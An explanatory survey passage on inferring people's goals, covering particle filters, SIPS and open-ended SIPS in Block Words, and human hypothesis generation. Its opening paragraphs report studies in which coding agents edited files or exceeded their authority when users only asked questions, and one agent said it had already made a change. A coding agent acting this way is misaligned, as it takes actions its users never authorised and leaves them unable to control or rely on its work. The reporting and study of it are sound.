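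*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes the opposite error in coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Lim and Neo cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model continue them as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek replied that the change was fully feasible and that it had already made it.

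People who ask about a fault often do want it fixed, so the agents may have inferred the higher goal correctly and still been wrong to act on it without permission. The counts also include minor edits. A person checked ten sessions and disagreed with the automatic judge about three, because the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the program's behaviour. After weighting, the person agreed with only 55% of the judge's positive verdicts.

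XYBench contains only requests that an assistant shouldn't take literally, while Lim and Neo's test contains only questions that it should answer without acting. A habit such as always looking for a higher goal and acting on it could raise an assistant's score on XYBench and lower it on the other test. Testing whether an assistant can choose the level of abstraction would require both kinds of prompt in the same test.

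Real coding sessions contain such a mixture. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes, broken an explicit constraint in 38% and gone beyond the stated scope in 10%, and some episodes fell into more than one category. In one case, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent produced a full migration workflow. These percentages don't measure how often agents infer goals at too high or too low a level, because misreading intent also includes inferring the wrong goal at the right level. They also leave out mistakes that developers fixed without comment.

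Developers can prevent some of these errors by stating the limits of a task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that contained rubbish, project files and the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request stated what it was allowed to do. When only that statement was removed, it exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs. Across the full benchmark, the rate for OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing, was between 0.2% and 4.5% depending on the underlying model. Three agents with more permissive designs had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%.

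## Particle filters over goals and partial plans

An assistant has to infer a person's goal while the person is still acting. Each new action changes the probabilities, and recalculating them from scratch every time would waste most of the earlier work. A particle filter, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a limited number of hypotheses and updates them as actions arrive. In goal inference, each hypothesis, or particle, consists of a goal and a guess about the person's plan. A particle's weight reflects how well it has explained the actions so far.

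### One step of a particle filter

Suppose an agent in a maze wants a red, yellow or blue gem, and each has a prior probability of one third. The filter draws particles from this prior, in this case one for each gem, and gives them equal weights. It then extends each particle by simulating what an agent with that goal would do next, and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of what the observer saw. The agent turns left, which has probability 0.80 under the red particle, 0.15 under the yellow and 0.05 under the blue. The new weights are therefore 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

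One particle now has most of the weight, so the filter would spend most of its computation on hypotheses that hardly matter. The effective sample size measures this problem:

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

Here the wᵢ are the weights, scaled to add up to one. Three equal weights give an effective sample size of 3, while 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 give 1.5. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, say 2, the filter resamples. It draws three new particles from the old ones, choosing each with probability equal to its weight, and makes the weights equal again. About half the time, all three will be copies of the red particle. The copies can still differ later, because each may continue its plan differently.

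Resampling directs computation to promising hypotheses, but in this example it removes every particle for the blue gem 86% of the time. A goal with no particles has an estimated probability of zero, which later evidence can't raise. Many filters therefore add a rejuvenation step, which proposes changes to particles, such as switching the goal from the red gem to the blue one, and accepts or rejects each change with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

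The filter doesn't have to draw goals from the prior. It can use any proposal distribution that gives every possible goal some chance, as long as it corrects for the difference with an importance weight:

importance weight = target probability / proposal probability

If the filter draws the blue gem half the time although its prior probability is one third, each blue particle starts with a weight of 2/3. If it draws each of the other two gems a quarter of the time, their particles start with a weight of 4/3. In the example above, the filter drew goals from the prior and actions from its model of the agent, so these probabilities cancelled in the weights, leaving only the probability of the observation.

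### An agent that plans a little at a time

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS models the agent as a boundedly rational planner, which tries to reach its goal efficiently but plans for only a limited time before it acts.

The agent's search budget, the number of situations it can examine before it moves, is random. After each situation there is a 5% chance that the agent loses patience, and it stops searching the second time this happens. The average budget is 38 situations, and very short or very long searches are unlikely.

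The agent uses its budget to run a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each situation, A* adds the length of the path there to a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always continues from the situation with the lowest total, f. The noisy version chooses a situation with probability proportional to exp(−f / γ). A situation whose total is one step higher is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen if γ is 0.1, but only 7.4 times less likely if γ is 0.5. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last situation it chose and searches again from there.

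The heuristic affects which mistakes the agent makes. In the test domain Doors, Keys and Gems, some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. An agent that estimates distance by counting squares and ignoring doors may walk up to a locked door before discovering it needs a key.

### How SIPS follows the agent

SIPS works as follows:

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior, and give each particle an empty plan and the same weight.
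2. When an observation arrives, calculate the effective sample size. If it is less than a quarter of the number of particles, resample and rejuvenate.
3. Move each particle forward using its plan. If the plan has run out or didn't anticipate the current situation, draw a new search budget, run the search and add the result to the plan.
4. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the situation the particle predicts.
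5. Add up the weights for each goal to estimate its posterior probability, and go back to step 2 for the next observation.

Step 3 saves the most computation. If a particle's plan covers the next ten actions and the particle stays on it, the algorithm doesn't need to search again until the eleventh. Ramírez and Geffner's method, by contrast, needs complete plans for every goal each time the observer updates the probabilities.

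Step 4 heavily penalises small prediction errors. In the grid tests, the assumed error in an observed position had a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so predicting a position one square away from the observed one reduces a particle's weight by a factor of about 3,000 relative to an exact prediction. A particle survives only if its plan reproduces the agent's path almost perfectly, so each goal needs several particles with different plans.

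Rejuvenation can change either the goal or the plan. In the paper's examples, the algorithm proposes a new goal a quarter of the time, favouring goals that the heuristic estimates to be close to the agent, and simulates a new path from the beginning. Otherwise it keeps the goal and replans from roughly where the particle's path departed from the observed one.

### Backtracking and failed plans

In one maze, an agent picks up a key, ignores a second key, unlocks a door and then turns back for the second key. It needs both keys to reach the blue gem. SIPS at first rated the yellow gem, which needs fewer keys, as the most likely goal, and switched to blue when the agent turned back.

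A noisy-rational model has trouble with this because it treats every step as a separate choice. Suppose an agent walks six steps past a key it needs. If β is 1 and each wrong step adds 2 to the path cost, a wrong step is 7.4 times less likely than a right one, and six wrong steps are about 160,000 times less likely than six right ones. A bounded planner can make the same detour because of one search that ended too early. If a tenth of searches end that way, the detour lowers the probability of the observed path by a factor of only ten. The true goal remains plausible, and the agent's return for the key can quickly make it the most probable goal.

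An agent can also make mistakes it cannot undo. In another maze, the agent uses its only key on a door that leads towards the blue gem without first collecting two other keys it needs, so it can no longer reach that gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method, which assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. In this maze, the method ended up giving all three gems equal probability. After a similar failure in a different maze, it inferred that the goal was the only gem still within reach. SIPS inferred the blue gem both times, because its simulated agents can also make plans that lead to dead ends.

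People seem to make inferences similar to those of SIPS. In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with the judgements of eight participants (five, according to the supplement) on ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-rational model.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test and added two kinds of error. Their simulated agents can carry out an action they didn't plan, or temporarily confuse their goal with a similar one. For example, a builder in Block Words stacks "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People chose "pear" as the likely goal as soon as all four letters were in the tower, while a noisy-rational model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach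 from "paer".

The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the mazes (18 participants) and 0.86 in Block Words (27 participants). The noisy-rational model did slightly better on action slips in the mazes. It also did well on planning mistakes in Block Words, perhaps because the builder had to undo only one or two actions. Modelling bounded planning therefore seems to help most when one bad plan leads to many wrong steps in a row.

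### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy in four domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three destinations. Doors, Keys and Gems also has three goals, Block Words has five, and Intrusion Detection has 20, each a combination of attacks on computer servers.

The experiments compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which calculates in advance how good each situation is for each goal and then applies the noisy-rational formula. Because Intrusion Detection has about 10³⁰ possible situations, Bayesian IRL could use only a sample of them. An "oracle" version sampled only situations that occurred in the test paths, which an observer couldn't know beforehand.

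The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter, half and three quarters of the path. The times are averages that include preparation.

| Domain | Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | SIPS | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.55 |
| | IRL | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| | Oracle IRL | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | SIPS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
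| | IRL | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 154 |
| | Oracle IRL | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 7.01 |
| Block Words | SIPS | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 4.15 |
| | IRL | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 63.6 |
| | Oracle IRL | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 2.12 |
| Intrusion Detection | SIPS | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 28.0 |
| | IRL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,069 |
| | Oracle IRL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

Ordinary IRL was no better than chance in Doors, Keys and Gems and in Intrusion Detection, because its advance calculation never converged. It did well towards the end of paths in Taxi, which has only 125 situations. The oracle version was more accurate than SIPS throughout Intrusion Detection, and by the three-quarter point in all four domains. So the noisy-rational formula can work well on these paths if the planning problem is solved first.

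The difference between 0.86 and 154 seconds in Doors, Keys and Gems also depends on how often the observer can reuse the preparation. IRL spent 3,326 seconds preparing and then 0.12 seconds on each step, while SIPS needed 3.3 seconds at the start and 0.70 per step. An observer who watched hundreds of people in the same maze could spread the preparation time over all of them. The two programs also ran on different computers and in different programming languages, which affects their times but not the number of situations they examined. SIPS examined about 2,100, compared with 250,000 for IRL.

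The tested version of Ramírez and Geffner's method was generally the most accurate. On inefficient Block Words paths, it ranked the right word first every time at all three points, compared with 80%, 90% and 97% for SIPS. However, it was slower, taking 39 seconds per step compared with 4.4 for SIPS, and about 330 compared with 27 in Intrusion Detection. Most of the test domains had no irreversible failures, so these accuracy figures hardly reflect the method's main weakness.

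### When the agent plans differently

The inefficient paths in these tests came from the planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested paths from other sources. Five people each completed 30 tasks, and at the three-quarter point SIPS ranked their true goal first in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the Block Words problems. In the same series of tests, its accuracy on simulated agents with matching settings was 73% for mazes and 87% for Block Words.

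A wrong heuristic could reduce accuracy more. When SIPS modelled Block Words agents as counting only the unfinished parts of the tower, its accuracy on agents with a better heuristic was 33%, compared with 77% when it modelled them with the right one. An observer may therefore need to know roughly how people judge their distance from a goal, as well as how far ahead they plan.

### Losing the right goal

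Particle filters are also common in tracking moving objects, where the particles spread out again as the object moves. In SIPS, the goal stays the same, so a goal that disappears in resampling can return only through rejuvenation. Suppose the true goal temporarily has a posterior probability of 2%, as it might while the agent is walking away from a key it needs. A single round of resampling would eliminate that goal 55% of the time with 30 particles, but only 0.2% of the time with 300.

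The results on inefficient Intrusion Detection paths may be an example of this. Halfway through, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 80% of cases, and the average posterior probability of the true goal was also 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A filter that always gave one goal a probability of 1, and was wrong one time in five, would produce these numbers. They were the same at the three-quarter point, so the additional observations didn't correct the errors. The accuracy tests didn't use rejuvenation, so losing the true goal would explain this.

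Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left it out because it was hard to tune and could slow the algorithm down. But the backtracking and failure examples needed it, along with 30 particles per goal instead of the ten used in the accuracy tests. In Alanqary and colleagues' model, the agent's current goal can change temporarily, but the intended goal, which the observer is trying to infer, stays fixed.

The number of particles also grows with the list of goals. At ten per goal, the five words in the original Block Words test need 50 particles, and a list of 807 words would need 8,070. Using fewer particles than goals risks leaving out the right goal. Ten random draws from 807 equally likely words would include the right one only about 1.2% of the time. Rejuvenation also depends on the list, because SIPS calculates the heuristic distance to every listed goal in order to propose a new one. The later open-ended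 version instead proposes words based on the blocks the builder has already stacked.

### Later versions of the planner

Later software made each update much faster. *Research Statement* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) reports that SIPS can process 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor and takes 13.3 milliseconds per step in a gem maze. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), describes using the approach with hundreds of possible goals.

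In the open-ended Block Words study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also replaced random partial plans with a search that always gives the same result for the same goal and history. At each step, the search uses a fixed budget to improve its estimates of the cost of each action, and the noisy-rational formula turns these estimates into probabilities. The agent can still be short-sighted because the estimates may be wrong, but the filter no longer needs several particles per goal to represent different plans.

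When the list of goals is short, there is little reason to sample. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) considered every goal on the list rather than a sample, to avoid random variation. Their assistant, CLIPS, infers goals from both actions and instructions, using a language model to estimate how likely an instruction would be under each plan. If the principal puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, CLIPS can infer that the table is for three people.

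CLIPS doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the principal's goal didn't require its help.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, extended the method to infer beliefs, rewards and the costs of actions. A language model turns a written description of a situation into a planning model, and an algorithm then evaluates every combination of goals, beliefs, rewards and costs. The algorithm stores and reuses the path costs it has already calculated, but the combinations still multiply, so three goals, six possible beliefs and three sets of action costs already give 54 hypotheses.

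In five versions of Doors, Keys and Gems with different rules, such as keys that open several doors, the system's inferences correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.79. When the researchers gave the language model the same planning model and asked it to infer the goal directly, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The explicit calculation therefore brought the inferences closer to people's, although OpenAI's o3, which used no planner, did slightly better than the full system in two of the five versions.

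A robot's plan also has to specify physical movements. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* evaluates its programs with a planner that chooses both the steps of a task and the movements that carry them out, and it models bounded rationality at both levels.

### Inferring the past from one scene

An observer may arrive too late to see any actions. If a fire alarm interrupts a builder in Block Words, someone who enters the room afterwards sees only half-built towers. To infer the intended word, the observer has to consider both how the builder could have produced those towers and what the builder would have done next.

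In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate how probable a scene is under each goal by averaging over complete paths that pass through it. They assume the observer is equally likely to see any moment along a path, so a scene that occurs once on a ten-step path gets a tenth of that path's probability.

An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated paths from possible starting points and discarded those that missed the observed scene. It needed over 300,000 simulated paths per goal in a grid of at most 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues instead start from the scene and sample each path forwards to the goal and backwards into the past, so every path passes through the scene. They adapted the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach the camera.

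The backward sampler favours earlier situations from which the agent would probably have moved to the present one. It corrects for these choices with importance weights. If the agent would make a move with probability 0.88 and the sampler chose it with probability 0.5, the sampler multiplies the path's weight by 1.76. At each backward step, the sampler also has a fixed chance of stopping, because otherwise it could extend a path into the past forever. To compensate, it raises the weights of the paths that continue.

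Chandra and colleagues report that ten samples per goal are enough for inferences of comparable quality, 30,000 times fewer than the earlier method used. The advantage varied in their direct comparisons. They measured how much probability would have to move between goals for each ten-sample estimate to match a reference answer based on 1,000 samples of their own method. In a small grid with two entrances, the average was 0.03 for their method and 0.06 for the earlier one. The averages were 0.36 and 0.99, respectively, in the block task, where the earlier method usually failed completely but ten samples of the new one still misplaced about a third of the probability.

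Inferences from the larger samples agreed well with the judgements of 200 participants, who saw similar scenes and inferred the agent's goal or which blocks someone had touched. The algorithm samples starting points and paths but still evaluates every goal, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling goals as well, using Markov chain Monte Carlo. This could work even though the algorithm only estimates each goal's likelihood, because the estimates are correct on average.

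## Proposing goals from cues in the observed behaviour

Random draws from a long list of goals will usually miss the right one. Someone watching Block Words instead guesses from the letters already stacked. When N goes on top of G, for example, they may think of "song". This is a cue-driven proposal, in which the part of a goal that the builder has already achieved suggests whole goals that include it.

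Programs that interpreted stories used a similar idea in the 1980s. Their technique, marker passing, spreads marks from each observed thing through a network of plans and their parts. Where marks from two observations meet, the program considers the plan that connects them. For example, marks from "supermarket" and "go" meet at "supermarket shopping". According to *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition* (Carroll and Charniak, 2013; first published in 1991), most of these programs found many more bad connections than good ones. Carroll and Charniak quickly calculated an upper limit on the probability of each suggestion while the marks were spreading, and dropped the improbable ones. They report that over 90% of the remaining suggestions were good. They also argue that marker passing suits a domain only if other evidence usually supports the plans it suggests.

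### Completing partial words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used partial words as cues in their open-ended Block Words study. Their algorithm, open-ended SIPS, adds a source of new goals to Sequential Inverse Plan Search. A model of which letters tend to occur together, learned from English word frequencies, completes the partial word. Completing a word takes about the same time however many words there are.

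There may be several towers on the table, so the program must first choose one to complete. It starts with the tower the builder has just added to, and compares the probability of its letters with that of an equally tall tower of random blocks. If the first probability is nine times the second, the program completes that tower 90% of the time. When it doesn't choose that tower, it checks whether the builder moved the last block to reach a block underneath, and tries to use one of the blocks underneath in a word. If it finds no promising option, it chooses from all the towers, favouring those that look like parts of words.

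After each action, the algorithm does the following:

1. Propose N new words from the cues.
2. For each new word, simulate a builder with that goal from the start, and use the result to calculate the word's weight.
3. For each word kept from the previous step, update the plan and multiply the weight by the probability of the latest action.
4. Resample the old and new words together until N particles remain, then merge identical ones and add up their weights.

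The weight of a new word is

weight = P(goal, plans, actions) / Q(goal)

The numerator is the word's prior probability times the probability of all the actions so far, because this planner always makes the same plan for the same word and history. It is divided by Q(goal), the probability that the cues would suggest the word. Without this division, the letters in the tower would count twice, once for suggesting the word and once for fitting it.

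Suppose the cues suggest "pink" with probability 0.25 and "link" with probability 0.05. Their prior probabilities are 0.002 and 0.001, and the actions so far have probability 0.1 under either word. Each proposal of "pink" gets a weight of 0.0008, and each proposal of "link" gets 0.002. The program proposes "pink" five times as often, so on average its total weight is twice that of "link", the same ratio as their prior probabilities.

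The program can't easily calculate Q, because different towers can suggest the same word, so it instead uses the probability of the word given the tower it chose. Suppose it chooses the towers "ink" and "p" equally often, and completes them as "pink" with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. Then Q is 0.25, and the correct multiplier, 1/Q, is 4. When the program proposes "pink", it has chosen "ink" 80% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 2.5, and "p" 20% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 10. The average multiplier is 4, so the shortcut adds random error but no bias.

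In the paper's main example, the builder puts I on top of N and K, and the observer thinks of "pink". The builder then puts T on P. The letters still read "ink", so the cue still suggests "pink", but a builder who wanted that word would now have to take T off. If T was on the table, picking it up wastes two actions and stacking it on P wastes two more. With β at 1, each of these choices is about 7.4 times less likely than the best one. Together they reduce the weight of "pink" by a factor of about 55, relative to a word for which both moves were efficient, so resampling will probably remove "pink".

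### The Block Words experiment

The researchers recruited 100 people in the US and showed each person 8 of 16 scenarios. The video of the builder paused at several points so participants could type new guesses and remove old ones. A correct word in a list of n guesses earned a bonus of ten cents divided by n. To compare people with the models, the researchers gave each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n and averaged these probabilities across participants.

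They excluded 36 of the 800 scenario responses because the participant never updated their guesses, and another 139 because the participant added guesses but never removed any. That left 625 responses, about 39 per scenario.

The scenarios fell into four conditions:

| Condition | What the builder does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | Stacks the letters more or less in order | The word is "drains" |
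| Irrational alternatives | Makes a move that counts against some words the letters suggest | M goes on F, so "take" is more likely than "make" or "fake" |
| Garden paths | Begins with moves that suggest the wrong word | Early moves suggest "atom" and "custom" |
| Uncommon words | Spells a long or unusual word | The word is "chump" |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared open-ended SIPS with two alternatives. One, exact inference, ran the planner for every dictionary word the blocks could spell. The other used the cues alone, without checking whether the builder's actions made sense for the suggested word.

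They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which adds up the smaller of each word's two probabilities and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no words in common score 0. Two distributions with an IoU of 0.35 share about 52% of their probability.

The IoU with people's average guesses was 0.33 to 0.36 for open-ended SIPS, depending on the number of particles, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for cues alone. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants in half, the halves agreed with each other at 0.44. The best version of open-ended SIPS, at 0.35, covered about a third of the distance from exact inference to the agreement between people.

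The advantage of open-ended SIPS over exact inference was clearest in the bottom-up friendly and garden-path conditions, where people's first guesses favoured completions of the first few letters and exact inference was initially much less certain. The advantage of open-ended SIPS over cues alone was clearest in the condition with irrational alternatives, where both it and people were considerably more accurate than the cues. In the "take" scenario, for example, only the cue-based method failed to reflect the significance of M being placed on F.

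### Why two particles fitted best

Open-ended SIPS matched people best with only two particles. The researchers averaged 100 runs of this version, much as they averaged the guesses of many people who each had a few words in mind. A single run can easily miss a word, and different runs miss different ones. With two particles, the variation between runs was also closest to the variation between people, whereas exact inference gives the same answer every time.

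Considering only a few hypotheses makes rare words easy to miss. In the "chump" scenario, the moves also fitted "jump" and "hump", and most people didn't think of "chump" until the last step. The two-particle filter largely missed it too, while exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier. If the cues suggest a word 1% of the time, making two proposals at each of ten steps gives only an 18% chance of proposing it. Exact inference includes the word from the start, however improbable it is.

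The evidence for two particles in particular is weak, because the IoU was 0.354 with two particles and between 0.336 and 0.342 with 5, 10, 20 or 50. The bonus also encouraged short lists. Someone who thought one word had a 40% chance of being right and another 20% would earn four cents on average by entering only the first, and three by entering both. People may therefore have considered words they didn't type. Some of the variation between participants could reflect experience, since 17 of them played word games daily and 20 almost never did.

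### Garden paths

A garden-path sentence leads the reader towards an interpretation that later words rule out. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" to be a noun. Levy, Reali and Griffiths (2008) used a particle filter with limited memory to model how people understand sentences as they read. Such a filter can discard the right interpretation while it still looks unlikely.

The risk grows with the length of the misleading part. If a filter has two equally weighted particles, one for each hypothesis, resampling eliminates one hypothesis half the time. Without new evidence or new proposals, both survive three rounds only one time in eight.

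Goal inference can go wrong in a similar way. In one Block Words scenario, people still gave high probability to "atom" and "custom" after the eighth action, although the early moves that suggested these words were only preparation for something else. The two-particle filter made the same mistake. Using the cues alone didn't reproduce it, because that method doesn't store earlier guesses and follows only the latest move.

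People held on to misleading guesses longer than the model did. Open-ended SIPS proposes new words after every action, so with more particles it tends to move away from a misleading guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may look for new hypotheses only at certain moments. The experiment's interface may also have contributed, because an old guess stayed on the list until the participant removed it. The researchers excluded people who never removed a guess, but others may have been slow to do so.

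### How the results depend on the settings

How the program chose a partial word made a large difference. The table gives the IoU with people's guesses for runs with two particles.

| Partial words the program tries first | Open-ended SIPS | Cues alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any tower that looks like part of a word | 0.294 | 0.211 |
| The tower the builder last added to | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| Words using blocks the builder has just uncovered | 0.302 | 0.226 |
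| The last tower, then uncovered blocks | 0.354 | 0.303 |

Two of the four versions of open-ended SIPS fitted the human data less well than exact inference did. The main version's better fit therefore depends on directing attention to the last move as well as on combining cues with planning. Planning still helped every version. With five particles and the weakest cues, it raised the average probability assigned to the true word from 0.071 to 0.162.

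Word frequencies also mattered. The letter model and the prior fitted people poorly when they used raw frequencies from everyday text, and adding particles didn't fix this. The best fit came from flattening the frequencies by taking their fourth root (a temperature of 4), so that a word 10,000 times as common as another is only ten times as probable. People playing a word game seem to consider a wider range of words than ordinary usage would suggest.

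The planner can use breadth-first search, which searches outwards in all directions, or A*, which favours promising situations. A* fitted people's guesses slightly less well but made the inferences about the goal more accurate, meaning that it gave the true word a higher probability on average.

| Method | Planner | Particles | Seconds per action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | Breadth-first | – | 7.31 | 0.153 |
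| Exact inference | A* | – | 37.95 | 0.186 |
| Open-ended SIPS | Breadth-first | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Open-ended SIPS | Breadth-first | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Open-ended SIPS | A* | 20 | 2.14 | 0.204 |
| Cues alone | None | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 |

Open-ended SIPS was about 90 times faster than exact inference with the same planner. It was also more accurate, which is surprising because it is meant to approximate exact inference. But exact inference gives the best answers on average only if the prior and the model of the builder are right, and here the researchers chose the words and moves by hand. The cues may have compensated for errors in the model. Chance may also have contributed, because in a separate comparison that apparently used the same settings, the two-particle version had an accuracy of 0.153, the same as exact inference.

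An assistant can't average its inferences over 100 runs as the researchers did. With two particles, the probability given to the true word had a standard deviation of 0.218 across runs, larger than its average. Fifty particles reduced this to 0.049 and still took less than a second per action. An assistant may therefore need many more particles than the number that best describes people.

### Do people infer goals this way?

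The good fit of open-ended SIPS is some evidence that people generate goals from cues and then check them against the builder's actions. But its best version beat exact inference by only about 0.04 in IoU, and the researchers had chosen the model's settings to match the same human responses. They first fitted the planner and the prior using exact inference, which should have favoured exact inference if anything. They then tuned settings that exact inference doesn't have, namely the choice of partial words, the number of particles and the tendency to stop at shorter words. A test on new scenarios with fixed settings would show how much of the advantage comes from this tuning.

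The 0.44 agreement between people is also only a rough upper limit for a model. It is measured between the averages of two groups of about 20 people, and both averages contain random variation. A model's predictions are compared with the average of all participants, which is more stable, so a perfect model could score above 0.44.

The results for irrational alternatives are the best evidence that people use more than letter cues, but they don't show that people simulate a plan for each word. A simpler rule, such as dropping a word when the builder covers or misplaces a letter it needs, would also favour "take" over "make" and "fake". The study didn't test a rule of this kind. The variation between people doesn't show that they simulate plans either, because although exact inference produces no variation, many kinds of random guessing would produce some.

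The experiment also tested a narrow kind of open-endedness. Participants had no list of possible goals, but they knew the goal was an English word and could see every available block, so they only had to recall a suitable word rather than work out what kind of thing the builder wanted. These limits made it possible to compare the models with exact inference, but they leave open whether the same process explains how people come up with less familiar goals.

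### Domains without word statistics

The weighting and resampling steps could work in any domain with a planner, but the letter model is useful only for words. Other domains need their own information about which subgoals tend to occur together. For example, boiling a kettle might suggest adding tea. The cues also have to narrow the possibilities. Carroll and Charniak point out that someone fetching a rope could be carrying out many plans.

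Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting such statistics from language models, or analysing a planning model to find which subgoals help to achieve others. Landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include, could help with the second approach. However, the landmark method in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* starts with a list of goals and finds the landmarks of each. To propose goals, a program would have to work in the other direction, from an observed landmark to goals that require it.

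No one seems to have directly replicated the Block Words experiment yet. The closest test in another domain may be *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (Siegel, 2025), an undergraduate thesis that compares Bayesian models with people's predictions in a cooking task called Recipe-Graph. The two were correlated, which supports Bayesian inference as a description of people's answers but doesn't by itself show where their hypotheses came from. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* reports a correlation of 0.88 between its model and the judgements of 60 people, who chose between two given goals and so didn't have to generate any.

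Ghose and colleagues extend the idea to a kitchen, where their robot uses what the person says as well as what they do. After each action, the robot adds and removes possible dishes using suggestions from a language model. The model also scores how well each dish fits, so the method does not use a planner to calculate how probable the person's actions would be under each goal.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest extension to a physical robot. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model repeatedly proposes goals such as "open the oven", based on the scene and on earlier goals. The robot then gives more weight to goals that it would pursue with movements like the person's. If no goal fits, it leaves the person in full control.

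The system decides how many proposals it needs by counting the goals that have come up only once. If two of 40 proposals name such goals, it estimates a 95% chance (1 − 2/40) that the next proposal would repeat an earlier goal, and stops. This estimate measures how thoroughly the system has sampled the goals the language model would propose, which may not include what the person wants.

Fu and colleagues set each goal's starting weight by how often the language model proposes it. A goal that makes up 12 of 40 proposals has a weight of 0.3 before the system drops goals proposed only once. Open-ended SIPS instead divides each goal's weight by the probability of proposing it, so that proposing a goal often doesn't make it more probable. Using the counts is reasonable if they reflect how often people have each goal in that situation. If the language model produces some goals more often for other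 reasons, the robot starts with a bias that evidence from the person's movements has to correct.

In a study, 12 participants spent less time steering with this system than without assistance, while their success rates and total times were similar. Eleven of them preferred it to the three alternatives. The study compared complete systems that also differed in how they moved the arm and learned from corrections, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from proposing new goals.

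## How people generate hypotheses about goals

In the Block Words experiment, an algorithm that kept only two words at a time matched people's guesses best. Psychologists have also seen signs in other tasks that people consider very few hypotheses. Some suggest this is because people approximate Bayesian inference by sampling. On this account, a few hypotheses come to mind, the more probable ones more often, and people ignore the rest.

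*Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) observes that people can come close to the Bayesian answer when an experimenter lists the hypotheses, but make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. Johannes Kepler, for example, had no particular preference for circles over ellipses, but he spent years trying to fit circles and other shapes to the motion of the planets before he thought of trying an ellipse.

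### When one sample is enough

Suppose a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes, and people have to guess its total baking time. The median guess is close to the Bayesian prediction. Individual guesses vary, with longer or shorter times coming up about as often as their posterior probability would suggest, as if each person had drawn one possible baking time at random and reported it. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same pattern in a study of more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two categories. The average answers matched a model that weighed every possible rule, but each person seemed to use only one or a few rules.

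Vul and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a reasoner loses by acting on one random sample. Suppose option A is right with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. A perfect reasoner always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. Someone who draws one sample from these probabilities and acts on it chooses A 70% of the time, and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Following the majority of three samples raises this to 61%. If every value of the probability that A is right is equally likely, the average accuracy is 50% for random guessing, 67% with one sample, 70% with three and 75% for the perfect reasoner. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

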